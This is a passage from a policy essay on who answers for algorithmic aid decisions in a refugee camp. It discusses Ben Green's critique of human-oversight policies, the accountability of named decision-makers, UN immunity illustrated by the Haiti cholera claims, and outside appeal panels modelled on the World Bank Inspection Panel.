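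A caseworker in the camp could face something similar. Mondaq's commentary warns that professionals who consistently defer to an agent may weaken their own legal defence, since people will ask whether they used the independent judgement their role requires. A doctor who can slow down can act on that warning, but a caseworker with a weekly quota and no knowledge of the family's language can do little about the risk.

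Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues more broadly against relying on human oversight. In a 2022 paper, which Crick summarises, he reviewed 41 policies that prescribe it and argued that they often assume people can do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. The promise of human review can then falsely reassure a legislature, which may accept a flawed algorithm it would otherwise reject, even though the review doesn't make the algorithm safe.

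Green proposes "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify why the algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and show evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For the camp, this would mean testing caseworkers with planted errors before launch and showing residents the results. If the caseworkers caught few errors, the aid organisation couldn't cite their presence to justify using the agent.

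Green's approach would move much of the responsibility from the caseworker to the people who chose the system, which seems right. But an agency could spend months on evidence while a slow or biased manual process continued, and majority approval wouldn't necessarily protect a minority. The approach works better if the agency must also present evidence about its existing process.

A defender of human decision-makers can accept most of Green's evidence and still want a named person to decide, because catching errors is only part of that person's role. A refused family needs someone who can explain the decision, listen to new facts and change the outcome, and a court needs to know whose decision it is reviewing. Crick cites a 2023 paper by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, *Humans in the Loop*, which finds that people in automated systems serve different purposes, including correcting errors,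 justifying decisions and being accountable for them. A caseworker who is mediocre at spotting the agent's mistakes may still be good at listening to a family's objection.

I find this reply convincing, but it supports naming someone with more power than the caseworker. The person who answers for a refusal should be able to hire interpreters, extend deadlines or stop the agent. In the camp, that person is the accountable owner, who approved the agent's use. The caseworker should still have to explain what she did and face consequences if she signs files without opening them. If she reviewed the file honestly under the conditions she was given, the organisation should treat the mistake as its own.

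### When no court will hear the claim

All of this assumes that the family can complain to somebody with power over the organisation, which may not be true in a refugee camp. Under a 1946 convention, the United Nations is immune from legal process unless it waives its immunity, and its specialised agencies have similar protection. Governments agreed to this so that a host country couldn't use its courts to control UN operations, which remains a good reason. But the immunity can also prevent a refugee from suing over a wrongful refusal.

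The convention requires the UN to provide other ways of settling private disputes, but people can find it hard to make the UN do so. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed around 10,000 people. The UN rejected the victims' claims for compensation, and American courts dismissed their lawsuit because the UN has immunity. In 2016 the UN apologised for its role and announced a $400 million plan to help, but governments contributed only a small part of the money. Immunity blocked even these claims, so a family that lost a few weeks of cash has little chance in court.

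Most charities have no such immunity, but suing one may still be unrealistic. The host country may have no data protection authority, or one without the staff to inspect a camp. Refugees may need permission to travel to a court, and a family may not want to sue the organisation that feeds it. The provider may be in a third country, and its contract may give the family no rights. CDAC Network's SAFE AI Framework is voluntary, so it doesn't close these gaps.

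An organisation can reduce the gap by agreeing to limits on its own power. It could let an outside appeals panel make binding decisions on claims up to a fixed amount, and set money aside to pay successful claims. A UN agency could do this by agreeing to arbitration while otherwise keeping its immunity. Donors could require such a panel as a condition of funding, which would also keep more careful organisations from bearing a cost that others avoid.

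A collective version might resemble the Inspection Panel of the World Bank, which also has extensive legal protection. Since 1993, people who believe that a project the bank finances has harmed them have been able to ask the panel to investigate whether the bank broke its own policies. At least two people must make the request together, and they don't have to prove a violation of national law. The panel can't order compensation, and the bank's board decides what to do about the findings. A panel for the camp could similarly let any group of residents ask whether the organisation had broken the community standard, and could go further by having the power to reopen every refusal with the same cause.
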